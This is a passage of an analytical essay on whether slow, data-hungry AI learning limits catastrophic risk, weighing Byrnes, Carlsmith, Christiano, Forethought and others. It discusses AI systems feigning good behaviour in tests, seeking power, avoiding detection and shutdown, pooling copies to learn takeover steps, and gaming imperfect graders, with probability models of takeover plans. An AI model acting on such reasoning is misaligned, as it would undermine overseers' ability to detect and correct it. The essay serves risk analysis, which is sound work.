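A student could also start with textbooks and a notepad, but Byrnes thinks her situation is different because her brain changes as she studies. After a few weeks, she understands a sentence that once meant nothing to her. If she could send her notes back to herself on the first day, they wouldn't help much, because she would still need weeks to learn the ideas. He thinks a frozen model is always in the position of the student on the first day.

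### Whether written reasoning removes the limit

Models don't have to do everything in one pass. When a model writes out its reasoning, each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next pass, so what the top layers worked out can reach the bottom layers as text. A model with 60 layers can still apply only 60 layers in a single pass, but over a thousand written tokens it can apply up to 60,000 in sequence.

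One of Byrnes's critics replied to him in a 2026 exchange that a model might work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to its own early layers, and consult it whenever the word came up again. The values it had already computed for the explanation would then serve a similar purpose to updated weights. Reinforcement learning could reward models for writing useful explanations, trying several versions and noticing when one hadn't worked. The critic agreed that current models are bad at this and that learning to do it might be very inefficient.

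Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations. The model's own notes are more text of the same sort, and the model has to interpret all of it again on each pass with the same fixed weights. Another participant pointed out that the channel is narrow, because everything the model has computed must pass through its choice of a single token before it can affect the early layers again.

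Byrnes is right about a single pass, because that limit comes from the design of the network. Once the model can write, though, his argument needs the much stronger premise that no text, however well chosen, could explain eigenvectors to the model well enough for it to take a useful next step. It's hard to see how anyone could establish this without experiments. The critic's reply also needs support, because it depends on models becoming good at something they now do badly, and this made the critic slightly less confident during the exchange.

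The coin network may be another problem for Byrnes's argument. Its weights contain only a general rule for updating, and it stores what it learns about a particular coin in its memory. A participant in the exchange similarly suggested that a language model's fixed weights may not need to contain an understanding of linear algebra, provided that they contain a good enough way of learning and the activations can hold the result. But counting heads and tails takes very little memory, and nobody knows whether the same approach would work for a set of concepts that depend on one another.

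*Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes a practical version of the critic's idea. Developers would train a model to write notes for later use and score it on both similar and dissimilar tasks, so that it also learned when to ignore the notes. They would penalise long notes, which would otherwise eventually outgrow the input. The proposal was untested, and its author thought the notes might become too dense for people to read. Developers could also let the weights change while the model works, as in test-time training, in which case Byrnes's argument about fixed weights would no longer apply.

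### What experimenters have tried

Experiments have confirmed that a frozen network can learn from its input on small problems, such as those involving coins or slot machines. One participant in the exchange with Byrnes also trained a small network to imitate a simple learning rule for slot machines over 50 rounds, and reported that it kept learning successfully up to round 100. This result counts against the broadest form of Byrnes's claim about imitation, but the rule the network copied is far simpler than the training of a neural network.

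*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a harder test, in which models had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from their input. With ordinary in-context learning, the models largely lost the first language when they moved on to the second. This suggests that knowledge from the input doesn't accumulate reliably, as it would have to for a model to keep building new concepts on earlier ones. But learning a language is still a fairly undemanding test of Byrnes's idea, because most of what people say in any language is about familiar things.

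In the closest test so far, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained language models on English text from before 1931, so the models had learned nothing about computers. The researchers then showed the models a few short Python programs and asked them to write others, with 100 attempts at each problem. The largest model, talkie, has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens.

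The models improved slowly as they got larger, but they did far worse than otherwise identical ones trained on web text, which includes code. All their correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. One example program encoded a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some grasp of inverse functions, but they say the ability is still far from notable.

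This is roughly what Byrnes would expect, but it isn't the experiment he described. Linear algebra is much older than 1931, so these models could have read about it. The model's download page, *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, lists an input length of 2,048 tokens, which is a few pages and far shorter than a textbook. For comparison, Transformer puts the capacity of Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro at roughly 2 million tokens, or about 25 novels.

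The old text also put the models at a disadvantage unrelated to new concepts. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, training on text transcribed by conventional scanning software gave a model only 30% of the performance it got from human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Some later material also got into the training data, since talkie knew about the United Nations, but this would tend to make the model look better at Python, if it had any effect.

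A fairer test would need a much stronger model, trained on text that excludes the chosen subject. The model would also need practice at long written reasoning and enough room in its input for the textbooks. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which would still be far less capable than the best current models.

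Byrnes also cites everyday evidence. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and some people who do highly original work report that models fall back on familiar ideas. He added that mathematicians had not seen models come up with useful new conceptual frameworks, but he wrote this before the most famous AI proofs of 2026, so that point needs rechecking. A proof of an old conjecture can combine known ideas cleverly or introduce a new one, and only a close study of the proofs could show which they do.

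Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, takes a position like Byrnes's on scientific invention. He argues that a language model could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's starting assumptions, but lacks the means to come up with the assumptions themselves. He bases this on the history of general relativity, which Einstein developed with very little experimental data. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested testing such claims by training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity. That would be harder than Byrnes's test, where the model gets the new ideas in a textbook and only has to use them.

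### How many new concepts AI research needs

Even if a frozen model can't learn linear algebra from its input, it may be able to do a great deal without learning anything comparable. Byrnes's critic argued that AI research already has well-developed ideas from statistics, machine learning and the engineering of fast software. Applying those ideas might produce plenty of improvements with very few new concepts. If so, models with fixed weights might be enough for Forethought's scenario, in which slow learners design fast ones. The brain-like AI that Byrnes expects is a larger step and may require concepts that no current model has.

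Byrnes's own account of ordinary programming allows for a good deal of harm from frozen systems. Another participant had pointed out that models can now finish software tasks that take a person eight hours, which seems to require at least some learning about an unfamiliar program. Byrnes replied that the model isn't learning at all when it does this. He said it had been trained on at least 2 billion lines of code, which would take a person about a hundred years to read day and night, and he thinks anyone who had read that much could complete such tasks by recombining what they already knew. Breaking into a computer system is often a software task of that length, so his account suggests that a frozen system could do it.

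## What each threat model requires an AI to learn

Breaking into a computer system is usually only one step of a harmful plan. The attacker also has to pick a target, stay hidden, turn the access into money or power, and respond to defenders trying to remove them. A system with fixed weights might be excellent at breaking in but fail at the later steps, so how much protection its slow learning provides depends on which steps the plan includes.

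Three questions help to sort these steps. Has the system practised the step, or something very like it, in training? If not, can it learn the step from the feedback it gets along the way? And if an attempt fails, can it try again? When a program guesses a password, it learns almost nothing from a wrong guess except that it was wrong. It can test billions of guesses against a stolen password file on its own computer, but a bank's website may lock the account after five. A program that relies on huge numbers of guesses will therefore do well with the file but badly with the website.

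Four threat models cover most of the fears about advanced AI: people misusing it, a system seeking power against its makers' wishes, a gradual loss of human influence, and the brain-like, fast-learning AI that Byrnes expects.

### Misuse by people

In the conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra asks the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan to imagine an experiment showing that an AI model can talk randomly chosen high-school students through making smallpox, and can help them order DNA and get past suppliers' identity checks. The model would need expert knowledge, the ability to explain it to a beginner, enough judgement to work out what had gone wrong from a beginner's description, and some skill at deception.

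The model in this scenario doesn't need to learn anything after release, because it teaches the student what it learned in training. The plan is more likely to fail in the laboratory, since text conveys manual skill poorly and a failed experiment can waste weeks. Narayanan asks whether advice is what would-be attackers lack. He would rather tighten screening of materials and customers than pause AI development, though he could accept some kind of pause if the evidence were strong enough and a pause would keep the ability from attackers. Screening has the advantage of working the same way however the model learned.

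A common argument about cyberattacks is that a large system may have a million points to probe, and an attacker with automated tools needs to find only one flaw. Narayanan replies that defenders can automate their searches too, and that a well-run system has several layers of defence, so one flaw shouldn't be enough. He wants regular contests like the Cyber Grand Challenge, which the American defence research agency DARPA ran until 2016. In it, automated attackers and defenders competed, and the defences had to respond in seconds. In 2025, he said cybersecurity was in "a pretty good place" and pandemic defence in a terrible one. His judgement of cybersecurity in particular could quickly go out of date.

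Finding a flaw in common software is close to the ideal task for a slow learner, because it can practise on a private copy and see at once whether an attack works. The later layers are harder to prepare for, especially if they include monitoring tools the firm built itself. But the attackers can do some of the adapting themselves, as the student does in the smallpox example.

### A system that seeks power

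The most careful account of how an AI system might take power from people is by Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written while he worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later raised it to more than 10%. The systems he has in mind have three properties:

- Advanced capability means outperforming the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
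- Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to show what would follow from gaining or losing power. The system could work out, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computers or if it tried to stop people turning it off.

AlphaGo has the second property because it plans its moves, but it lacks the third because it models only the game of Go.

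Carlsmith says he doesn't assume that such a system can modify itself or keep learning after release. He also objects that the contrast between "AGI" and "narrow AI" tends to conflate the ability to learn tasks with the ability to perform them. His own condition is about performance, and a collection of smaller systems could meet it together. He says even a specialised system could be very dangerous if it had the other two properties. His examples include one highly skilled at breaking into computers and copying itself, and one that can design a new virus.

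Pretraining may supply much of the strategic awareness, because people have written so much about money, politics and war. So a system that needs a lot of data to learn could meet all three conditions before its release, even if it learned nothing afterward.

Learning still comes into Carlsmith's argument in several places. He thinks it is easier to stop a system acquiring dangerous new abilities if its weights stay fixed. If someone called Bob learns to hack into bank accounts, he becomes more likely to consider plans that involve doing so, and an AI system's behaviour might change with its abilities in the same way. (Whether its aims might change as well is a separate problem.)

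A system that seeks power may also lack some of the abilities it needs. Carlsmith points out that gaining them can take computation, data, and trial and error limited by how fast the real world responds. He adds that if the original training used enormous resources, further improvement could take even more. Inefficient learning therefore partly limits what such a system can do. Suppose a system has copied itself onto a few thousand stolen computers. The copies can use every skill they already have, but they probably can't repeat a training run that filled a data centre. A much more efficient method might let them learn new skills without one.

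Carlsmith's definition of a dangerous system doesn't include fast learning, but efficient learning may also be how developers reach advanced capability. He doubts that anyone could collect enough examples to train a system directly to run a company well or design a good railway network. Developers might have to train a broad ability and rely on it to carry over, as GPT-3's general training on text did when OpenAI adapted it to writing code. Here he draws on Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). He adds that the cheapest route to widespread automation may be agents that can learn almost any new task very efficiently.

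### A gradual loss of influence

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, describes a slower catastrophe in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first half of his story, AI makes it much easier to achieve goals that people can measure and does far less for goals they can't. For example, you can use trial and error to find messages that get Bob to vote for Alice, but not to help him decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because you can't promptly tell whether you succeeded. Similarly, a police force could use AI to reduce reported crimes without preventing any.

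This story involves the kind of learning that data-hungry systems do best, with many attempts and a clear score. Their weakness at everything else adds to the risk, because it leads to measurable goals being pursued at the expense of other goals. Companies raise profits by manipulating customers, investors get advice that makes them feel influential, and people gradually lose the power to steer events by reasoning. Christiano expects that there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer for a while.

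In the second half of Christiano's story, some systems seek influence for themselves. Such a system would score well in training, since doing what its trainers reward is a good way to gain influence. It would then make itself useful and look harmless until people could no longer recover from a large failure of automation. Christiano suggests that the collapse might start with a war or a natural disaster. Some automated systems fail, which moves conditions further from those the other systems were trained on, and more of them fail. Poor adaptation therefore helps cause the collapse. Faster learners might keep the power stations running, but a fast learner that also wanted influence could be worse.

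The systems Christiano describes can adapt their behaviour to reach their goals, and they keep getting better at manipulation. But this improvement doesn't have to happen inside a released model. He says the concern is the same whether the trial and error happens through ordinary training or through engineers adjusting an automated company.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a similar scenario that doesn't require any system to seek power. They argue that economies and governments serve people tolerably well because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI replaces most workers, people lose their main source of income, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to do what its citizens want. Companies that insist on human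 oversight fall behind those that don't. In the milder version, people remain well off but stop influencing what the economy does. In the harsher version, they can no longer afford land, energy or food, because AI systems put these to more profitable use.

In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI has to be a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost every role, but it doesn't have to learn after release. Among its advantages over human workers, they mention that firms can copy it for the price of the computing and quickly retrain it for new tasks, so the learning can take place at the developer.

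If Patel is right that many jobs require new learning every day, people would keep part of their work, and some of their bargaining power, until AI systems could learn on the job. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A shortage of training data for the remaining jobs might interrupt that progress. This is the best argument that slow learning protects people from gradual disempowerment, but it suggests delay more than safety. Losing two-thirds of all jobs would already weaken the dependence that Kulveit and colleagues think keeps governments in line.

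*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as the work of many agents, with no single defining event. It can still become irreversible. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI employees. By then, he said, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workforce would be powerful enough to block any attempt to go back. These AIs wouldn't have to learn quickly, as long as there were enough of them and they did the work that mattered.

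### Byrnes's brain-like learner

Byrnes's threat model is the only one of the four that includes fast learning by definition. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he says that AGI is about being able to work things out, not about already knowing them. He imagines a million fast copies of an AI with the talents of the mathematician John von Neumann. Their training included nothing about cryptocurrency, so when asked about it, they spend a day reading and experimenting with code. That day is equivalent to months or years for them, and by the end they understand cryptocurrency more deeply than any human expert.

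A test given the day before would have missed this. Byrnes makes the general point that a system that keeps learning may fail to understand something when its developers check, then figure it out later. Failing a test is better evidence that a frozen system lacks an ability, although tools or more computation might still change the result.

He also expects this kind of AI to need remarkably little computation. He guesses that one gaming chip could train a system to human level, and that with many chips in parallel the training might take a couple of weeks. Tens of thousands of groups could then afford to do it. He thinks getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of research. In that case the developers might never release an early version, and the public would get no experience of weaker systems.

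The catastrophe he describes requires more than fast learning. *Foom & Doom 2* adds the claim that, without a conceptual breakthrough, such a system would pursue its goals ruthlessly and be indifferent to whether people live or die. The model also depends on a relatively simple learning method that nobody has found. His evidence is that humans invented farming and later rockets without any redesign of the brain. This is good evidence that such a method exists, but much weaker evidence about how little computation an artificial version would need or how quickly researchers would improve it once they had it. If he is wrong about those, the other three threat models are unaffected.

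### Putting the questions to each step

The table applies the three questions to the main steps. The answers are rough judgements, and better training could change some of them.

| Threat model | Step | Practised in training? | Learnable from feedback? | Can it try again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse (biological) | Guide a beginner through laboratory work | Partly, from text | Slowly, through the beginner's reports | Usually, at a cost in time and materials |
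| Misuse (biological) | Get past a supplier's checks | Little | Yes, since orders succeed or fail | A few times, before someone reports it |
| Misuse (cyber) | Find a flaw in common software | Yes | Yes, within seconds | Yes, on a private copy |
| Misuse (cyber) | Stay inside a defended network | Partly | Poorly, since silent defenders may be watching | Seldom |
| Power-seeking | Look well behaved in tests | Yes | Yes, during training | Often, until someone notices |
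| Power-seeking | Gain money and computing power | Partly | Yes | Often, on a small scale |
| Power-seeking | Defeat an organised human response | No | Only once it is under way | Probably not |
| Gradual loss | Do most paid work | Yes, for common tasks | Yes, where someone can measure the result | Yes |
| Gradual loss | Run firms and agencies by measured targets | Partly | Yes for the target, poorly for what people want | Yes |
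| Brain-like learner | Master an unfamiliar field | Not needed | Yes | Yes, mostly in private |
| Brain-like learner | Overpower all rivals | No | Partly, through private experiments | Perhaps not |

A slow learner has most of what it needs for the gradual scenarios, because the steps are common tasks that produce plenty of data, and companies can tolerate mistakes in them for years. Narayanan thinks the consequences of errors explain much of why AI agents work well for some tasks and not others. He says AI research tools became useful sooner than shopping agents because a poor report is less of a problem than a wrong purchase.

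Of these threat models, power-seeking varies most in how much its steps require an AI to learn. Ordinary training covers some steps thoroughly, but defeating an organised response would be new to the AI, feedback would come late, and it might get only one attempt. The importance of learning efficiency therefore depends largely on how much weakness at one step lowers the whole plan's chance of success.

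### A plan with one unfamiliar step

Here is an invented example. A plan has ten steps, and all of them must succeed. The system has practised nine, and gets each one right 95% of the time. The tenth is unfamiliar, and each attempt at it has a 10% chance of success. With one try at everything, the chance that the plan works is

$$0.95^9 \times 0.10 \approx 0.063$$

or about 6%. Now suppose that the system can attempt the unfamiliar step twenty times and that the attempts are independent:

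$$0.95^9 \times \left(1 - 0.90^{20}\right) \approx 0.554$$

This is about 55% without any learning. The practised steps limit the total to 63%, however often the system repeats the unfamiliar one. More training on the practised steps would raise that limit, to 91% if each were 99% reliable.

Failures may also have consequences. If each one has a 20% chance of ending the plan, because someone notices, the system may get only a few attempts. Let *p* be its chance of eventually completing the unfamiliar step. It succeeds at once with probability 0.10. Otherwise it fails but survives with probability 0.90 × 0.80, and is back where it started. So

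$$p = 0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.80 \times p, \qquad p = \frac{0.10}{0.28} \approx 0.357$$

Multiplying by the 63% for the other nine steps gives about 22.5%, even with no limit on the number of tries.

A fast learner would do better. Suppose it learns enough from one failure to raise its chance of success on every later attempt to 80%. The table compares this learner with the system that learns nothing from failure, for different chances that a failure ends the plan.

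| Chance that a failure ends the plan | Plan succeeds, no learning | Plan succeeds, fast learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.0% | 63.0% |
| 5% | 43.5% | 59.5% |
| 20% | 22.5% | 49.5% |
| 50% | 11.5% | 31.5% |
| 100% | 6.3% | 6.3% |

When failures have no consequences, the slow system eventually succeeds, and efficiency only saves time. When failures set the system back or are likely to be noticed, fast learning can more than double the chance of success. But if the first failure always ends the plan, learning from failure doesn't help, because the system never gets to use the lesson. It would need to work out the step beforehand by reading, watching or experimenting in private, which Byrnes's learner is also supposed to be good at.

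This result depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. The 10% might instead mean that one system in ten has the right idea and the other nine never will. In that case twenty tries are no better than one, and the chance stays at 6%. Real cases probably lie in between, since a system that varies its approach will benefit somewhat from repetition.

The system may also choose not to try if it expects to be caught. Carlsmith expects systems with more strategic awareness to be better at predicting which attempts people will detect, so they might make fewer attempts that would fail. This skill would be hard to learn for anyone who rarely sees a real attempt. If a system has it, people will see fewer failures and may wrongly conclude that the danger has passed.

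### Whether anyone can practise taking over a society

A model can practise programming because a computer can run its programs millions of times and return the results. It has no comparable way to practise taking control of a country, let alone the world. History offers few examples, they differ from one another, and a serious attempt that fails may put everyone on guard, so a system that needs a great deal of experience would never get enough. Its plan would then contain several steps like the unfamiliar one in the example, each with few chances to try again. If two such steps each had a 10% chance of success and allowed only one try, the whole plan's chance of success would be well under 1%.

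Cotra comes close to this objection when she asks how well training on games, code and simulations would transfer to surviving outside the laboratory, making money and avoiding shutdown. She says this is difficult to test because outsiders don't know what the training data contains and so can't tell what is new to a model. Narayanan thinks that AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real work inside real organisations, and that this limits the speed of progress. He would change his mind if skills from games carried over well to open-ended tasks, or if someone built convincing simulations. A convincing simulation of a takeover would have to show how millions of people would react to something they had never experienced, which its makers wouldn't know.

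One reply is that taking over a society divides into more familiar skills. Carlsmith's list of ways to gain power includes hacking, earning or stealing money, hiring people, influencing politics and hiding. People already do all of these things and have written plenty about them. In *What failure looks like*, AIs first gain influence largely by providing useful services and giving advice that seems sensible, which is close to what companies train their models to do. People who have seized power usually hadn't practised doing so, but for some of them it was enough to have spent years learning about armies, parties and other people.

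This reply seems right about the early steps but less convincing once other people start to fight back, since skill against an opponent depends on the opponent. Narayanan doubts that "running a successful company" is a fixed ability, because if everyone has the same AI, it gives nobody an edge. Carlsmith similarly notes that a system trying to hack would face the defences of its own time, and that defenders would have AI too. He also notes that outperforming the best individual is different from outperforming large organisations with good technology. A system with every skill on the list could still lose, just as OpenAI Five lost once its opponents had studied it.

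Another reply is that copies can pool what they learn. A thousand copies could each try something different and share the results, so the group would gain experience much faster than any single copy. Carlsmith thinks copies may be able to share information and coordinate far better than groups of people can. This could make up for much of a system's slowness in learning, at least when the lesson can be conveyed in a written note.

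But the copies also produce more failures that someone might notice. If each failure has a 20% chance of being noticed, the chance that twenty of them all go unnoticed is about 1%. If each has a 1% chance, it is about 82%. Pooling therefore works well only when each failure is unlikely to be noticed. Copies with the same weights are also likely to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are probably far from independent.

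The objection is weakest against gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require a decisive plan. Kulveit and colleagues describe thousands of companies and governments that each replace people for their own reasons. If one company's attempt to automate its accounts goes badly, it can wait a year and buy a better system, and nobody treats the failure as an attack. Over time, repeated attempts like this give society enough practice to run without people.

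Defenders also find it hard to practise. Carlsmith compares dangerous AI to an engineered virus that could kill nearly everyone, where the people in charge can't rely on trial and error because one error could be the last. Narayanan would like weaker systems to spread first, so that societies can build up defences as the systems improve. Christiano warns against relying on this, because people who are good at stopping small failures may never get a medium-sized one to learn from. Cotra worries that companies will use simulations and internal work almost exclusively to develop a flexible system that learns from very few examples. Everyone else would then have had no practice when they first had to deal with it.

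## Forecasts of AI research speeding itself up

Cotra worries that companies will develop a fast learner out of public view. This would happen soonest if AI systems did most of the development, which Forethought expects to happen in three phases. First, companies scale up today's methods until AI systems match people at AI research. Those systems then set off the software intelligence explosion that produces a more efficient learning method. Finally, companies use that method to teach AI most of the other jobs in the economy.

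Forethought expects the AI systems that begin the explosion to still be slow learners, needing far more data than a person to pick up a new skill but making up for it by being fast, knowledgeable and extremely numerous. It dates the start of the explosion to the point where a company's AI systems, working without people, would make about as much research progress as its human researchers would with no AI newer than 2020. People and AI would also be good at different things, so together they might achieve ten times as much as the people alone.

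Forethought suggests several ways AI researchers might find a method that learns from little data. They could improve training from scratch, generate practice data from a little real experience, search for entirely new designs by running many experiments in parallel, or extend in-context learning. Forethought thinks extending in-context learning would require a model to store its thoughts in a richer form than words. The human brain shows that learning from little data is possible, but it's less clear that AI researchers are getting closer to doing this. Forethought is unsure how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved so far.

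AI research suits a slow learner in one respect. A system can test an idea by training a small network and checking its score, which is quick, private and easy to repeat. An AI with mediocre judgement might make progress by testing ten thousand ideas that a good researcher would narrow down to fifty, if it had enough computing power.

### Where data could run short

Forethought distinguishes shortages of data quantity, quality and coverage. For example, a company might have 10,000 recordings of junior accountants preparing budgets. Another 10,000 such recordings would add quantity. Recordings of the country's best accountants preparing budgets would add quality. Recordings of someone auditing a factory would add coverage, because they show a skill missing from the collection.

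Gaps in training data could seriously delay the first phase. Companies have huge amounts of computer code but few records of how a good researcher decides which experiment to run. If reinforcement learning on one task still helps only a little with others, companies may have to build practice tasks for most parts of the research process, or record their researchers' screens.

Forethought doesn't expect the amount of data to hold back the intelligence explosion itself, because software progress means getting the same abilities from less computation and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data across experiments.

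Data quality is more of a problem once AI is better than people. Companies now improve their data largely by drawing on human skills. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from. When an AI system is better than any banker, nobody can show it how to improve. It would have to produce better examples itself, perhaps by thinking about a problem for a long time and training its successor on the result. It could also practise on problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Forethought expects this to work but to be harder than copying experts.

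Forethought calls one such shortage the "paradigm tax". Language models are trained on millions of tutorials, posts and programs about the Transformer, the network design they are built on. If an AI system invents a replacement, the only material about it at first will be the system's own notes. A good human researcher could learn the new design from one paper and a few weeks of practice. An AI system that learns slowly might not be able to, so switching to a better design could make it worse at research.

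The AI could write the missing tutorials and exercises itself. That takes computation, and models often learn less from AI-written text than from human writing. Or the company could stay with familiar designs, which avoids the need for this material but gives up the improvements from new designs.

The paradigm tax affects whether slow learners can do the research needed to produce a fast one, a question Patel left open in June. Forethought thinks they can, but more slowly, and would be surprised if all the data shortages together made the intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. This is a judgement, and Byrnes's linear-algebra argument is a reason to doubt it. If a model can't learn a new field from a few textbooks, it might need a whole library of text about each new design. The models trained on text from before 1931 could barely program after seeing a few examples, which suggests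 that the tax is large, at least for small models.

### Why a constant handicap only delays an acceleration

Forethought argues that these shortages would make every step of the explosion harder by about the same amount, so each step would still be shorter than the last. For example, suppose that the first big improvement takes 12 months, the next takes 8, the one after that 5.3, and so on, with each taking two-thirds as long as the one before. The total is

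$$12 + 8 + 5.3 + \dots = \frac{12}{1 - \tfrac{2}{3}} = 36 \text{ months}$$

If a shortage of data makes each step 50% longer, the steps take 18, 12 and 8 months, and the total is

$$18 + 12 + 8 + \dots = \frac{18}{1 - \tfrac{2}{3}} = 54 \text{ months}$$

The delay is a year and a half, and progress still accelerates. (No real process could go through infinitely many steps in 54 months. Long before that, the length of training runs or some other limit would intervene.)

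The result depends on the handicap being the same at every step. The table shows how the result changes if the handicap affects only the first two steps, or if it compounds, so that the second step takes 2.25 times as long as it would without the handicap, the third 3.375 times as long, and so on.

| Handicap | First four steps, in months | Total, in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 8, 5.3, 3.6 | 36 |
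| 50% on every step | 18, 12, 8, 5.3 | 54 |
| 50% on the first two steps only | 18, 12, 5.3, 3.6 | 46 |
| 50%, compounding | 18, 18, 18, 18 | No limit |

If the handicap compounds, AI research does not accelerate at all. The handicap could compound if each new design built on the last one and the AI never fully understood any of them, so that it faced more and more unfamiliar ideas. Forethought instead thinks companies will eventually develop training methods that can teach a model any new concept, which would end the handicap.

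The example also assumes that the steps would get shorter without a handicap. Forecasters often discuss this using *r*, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time total research doubles. In the simplest model, if *r* is 1.5, each doubling of efficiency requires about 1.59 times as much research as the one before. But the AI systems now do research twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 1.59 / 2, or about 0.79 times as long. If *r* is 0.75, each doubling requires about 2.52 times as much research and takes 1.26 times as long, so progress slows and the explosion ends.

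This matters because some software improvements give their full benefit only in larger training runs, which a company can't keep enlarging without more hardware. Forethought says this limit might halve *r*, as in the example, and could very plausibly prevent a software intelligence explosion. It classes the problem as a shortage of computation, so its main claim about data still holds. But computation probably matters more than data for predicting whether the explosion will happen.

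### Reed's case that the practice data doesn't exist

Reed accepts that AI may automate AI research. He mainly objects to the last phase of the forecast, in which the resulting systems quickly become good at everything else, arguing that even an efficient learner needs some data.

Reed distinguishes text about a task from a record of someone doing it. Code is unusual because the text is the work itself. For most other tasks, people have left descriptions and advice, and Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. His example is the card game Dominion. There is plenty of strategy advice online, and a language model can write well about the game, but it isn't great at playing it.

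Forethought replies that companies can collect the data once they have an efficient learner. If 1,000 people in a given job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Many firms would be reluctant to share such data, but Forethought expects AI companies to offer exclusive deals, and competition to put growing pressure on firms that refuse. It guesses that AI would learn most of the work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

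On this view, Reed is partly right, because the learning still has to wait for contact with the outside world. The two disagree about how long the learning would take and how much of it the public would see. Reed also thinks some of the data can't be collected from existing workers, because it doesn't exist until people respond to what the AI does. He describes spending weeks planning for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours to play, and finding his plans useless within five minutes. Even a perfect learner would have to play the game, but it might need three games where a less efficient learner needs three million. When each game takes all day, that difference determines whether a system can learn the game at all.

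They disagree more sharply over whether AI systems in a data centre could recognise a good learning method if they found one. Reed doubts it, because the tests they would use are imperfect. On SWE-bench, a benchmark for fixing software bugs, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. A system that used such graders to improve itself might mainly get better at producing solutions that pass.

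Forethought replies that learning methods carry over to new subjects much better than trained skills do, as in its example of chess and Go. Researchers developed the Transformer for text, for instance, but it also works for images, sound and robots. Companies could develop a method on code and mathematics, then try it on an online game, specialised accounting software and old government computer systems. If a system using the method learned all of those quickly, it would probably learn other jobs quickly too.

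Forethought seems to have the better argument for ordinary work, but its favourite example, the human brain, supports Reed in one way. Brains evolved to cope with predators, rivals and liars, whereas an AI learning to use accounting software faces no opponent. A method chosen for learning quickly from quick, accurate feedback might do much worse when feedback is delayed or deliberately misleading. This weakness would matter little in most office jobs, but it would matter a lot for a system trying to defeat an organised human response.

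### Slower and faster alternatives

AI could also improve itself without an explosion. One argument is that language models may think a hundred times faster than people, but they learn deep new skills only when a company trains a new version, which takes weeks or months. If AI systems automated the whole process of training their successors, they might make the same kinds of improvements that human researchers would, but they wouldn't properly absorb each important new idea until the next version was trained.

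This slow self-improvement still leaves people in danger. Money from language models has paid for enormous data centres, so anyone who found a much better learning method could scale it up far faster than ten years ago. The discovery might come from people, or eventually from the language models.

Byrnes expects the danger to come from just such a discovery, and he doesn't think self-improvement is necessary for it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he uses a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the speed of improvement is the effort that goes into it divided by the difficulty:

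$$\text{rate of change of intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

People who expect language models to bring about an intelligence explosion usually assume that progress is hard and getting harder, but that AI researchers will add effort even faster. Byrnes thinks progress will be easy once someone has the right method. In *AI 2027*, getting from impressive systems to superintelligence takes millions of person-years of research, whereas Byrnes estimates at most about 30 person-years, over two years at most. He also thinks that by the time a system built this way could do excellent AI research, the most dangerous step would already be over.

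Byrnes compares the missing method to a proof that is simple in hindsight but very hard to find. In 2025 he cited the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, to argue that a large reward doesn't guarantee a quick solution. Anthropic's mathematicians, working with the company's model Claude, proved the hypothesis in November 2026, which makes the example awkward for his view that language models will only ever be research tools. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *留给人类的时间不多了* (2026), reports that the computer-checked proof is about 17 million lines long. A system that needs a lot of data to learn can therefore help with at least some problems of this kind, though a proof of that length isn't the short, elegant insight Byrnes has in mind.

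He also says he isn't sure he would care if language models found the new method, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards. So on his view, the abilities of today's systems affect when the danger arrives more than how bad it will be. He guesses that AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away.

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that even people who think AI needs a breakthrough shouldn't assume that it is far off. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted *T* years has an even chance of lasting another *T*. In its usual form, the chance that the wait ends within the next *t* years is

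$$P = \frac{t}{T + t}$$

The Transformer is nine years old, so the chance of another advance as important within three years is 3/(9 + 3), or 25%. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, and the same rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within about five years.

The formula uses only one fact about AI, a date, and an advance as important as the Transformer might not improve sample efficiency. The result also depends on which past advance one chooses. The formula works better as a warning against confidence than as a forecast. Alexander's other point is stronger. ChatGPT came five years after the Transformer, and he says that companies spent most of that time scaling up. A new method could be scaled up sooner because the hardware would already exist.

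### What METR found at Anthropic

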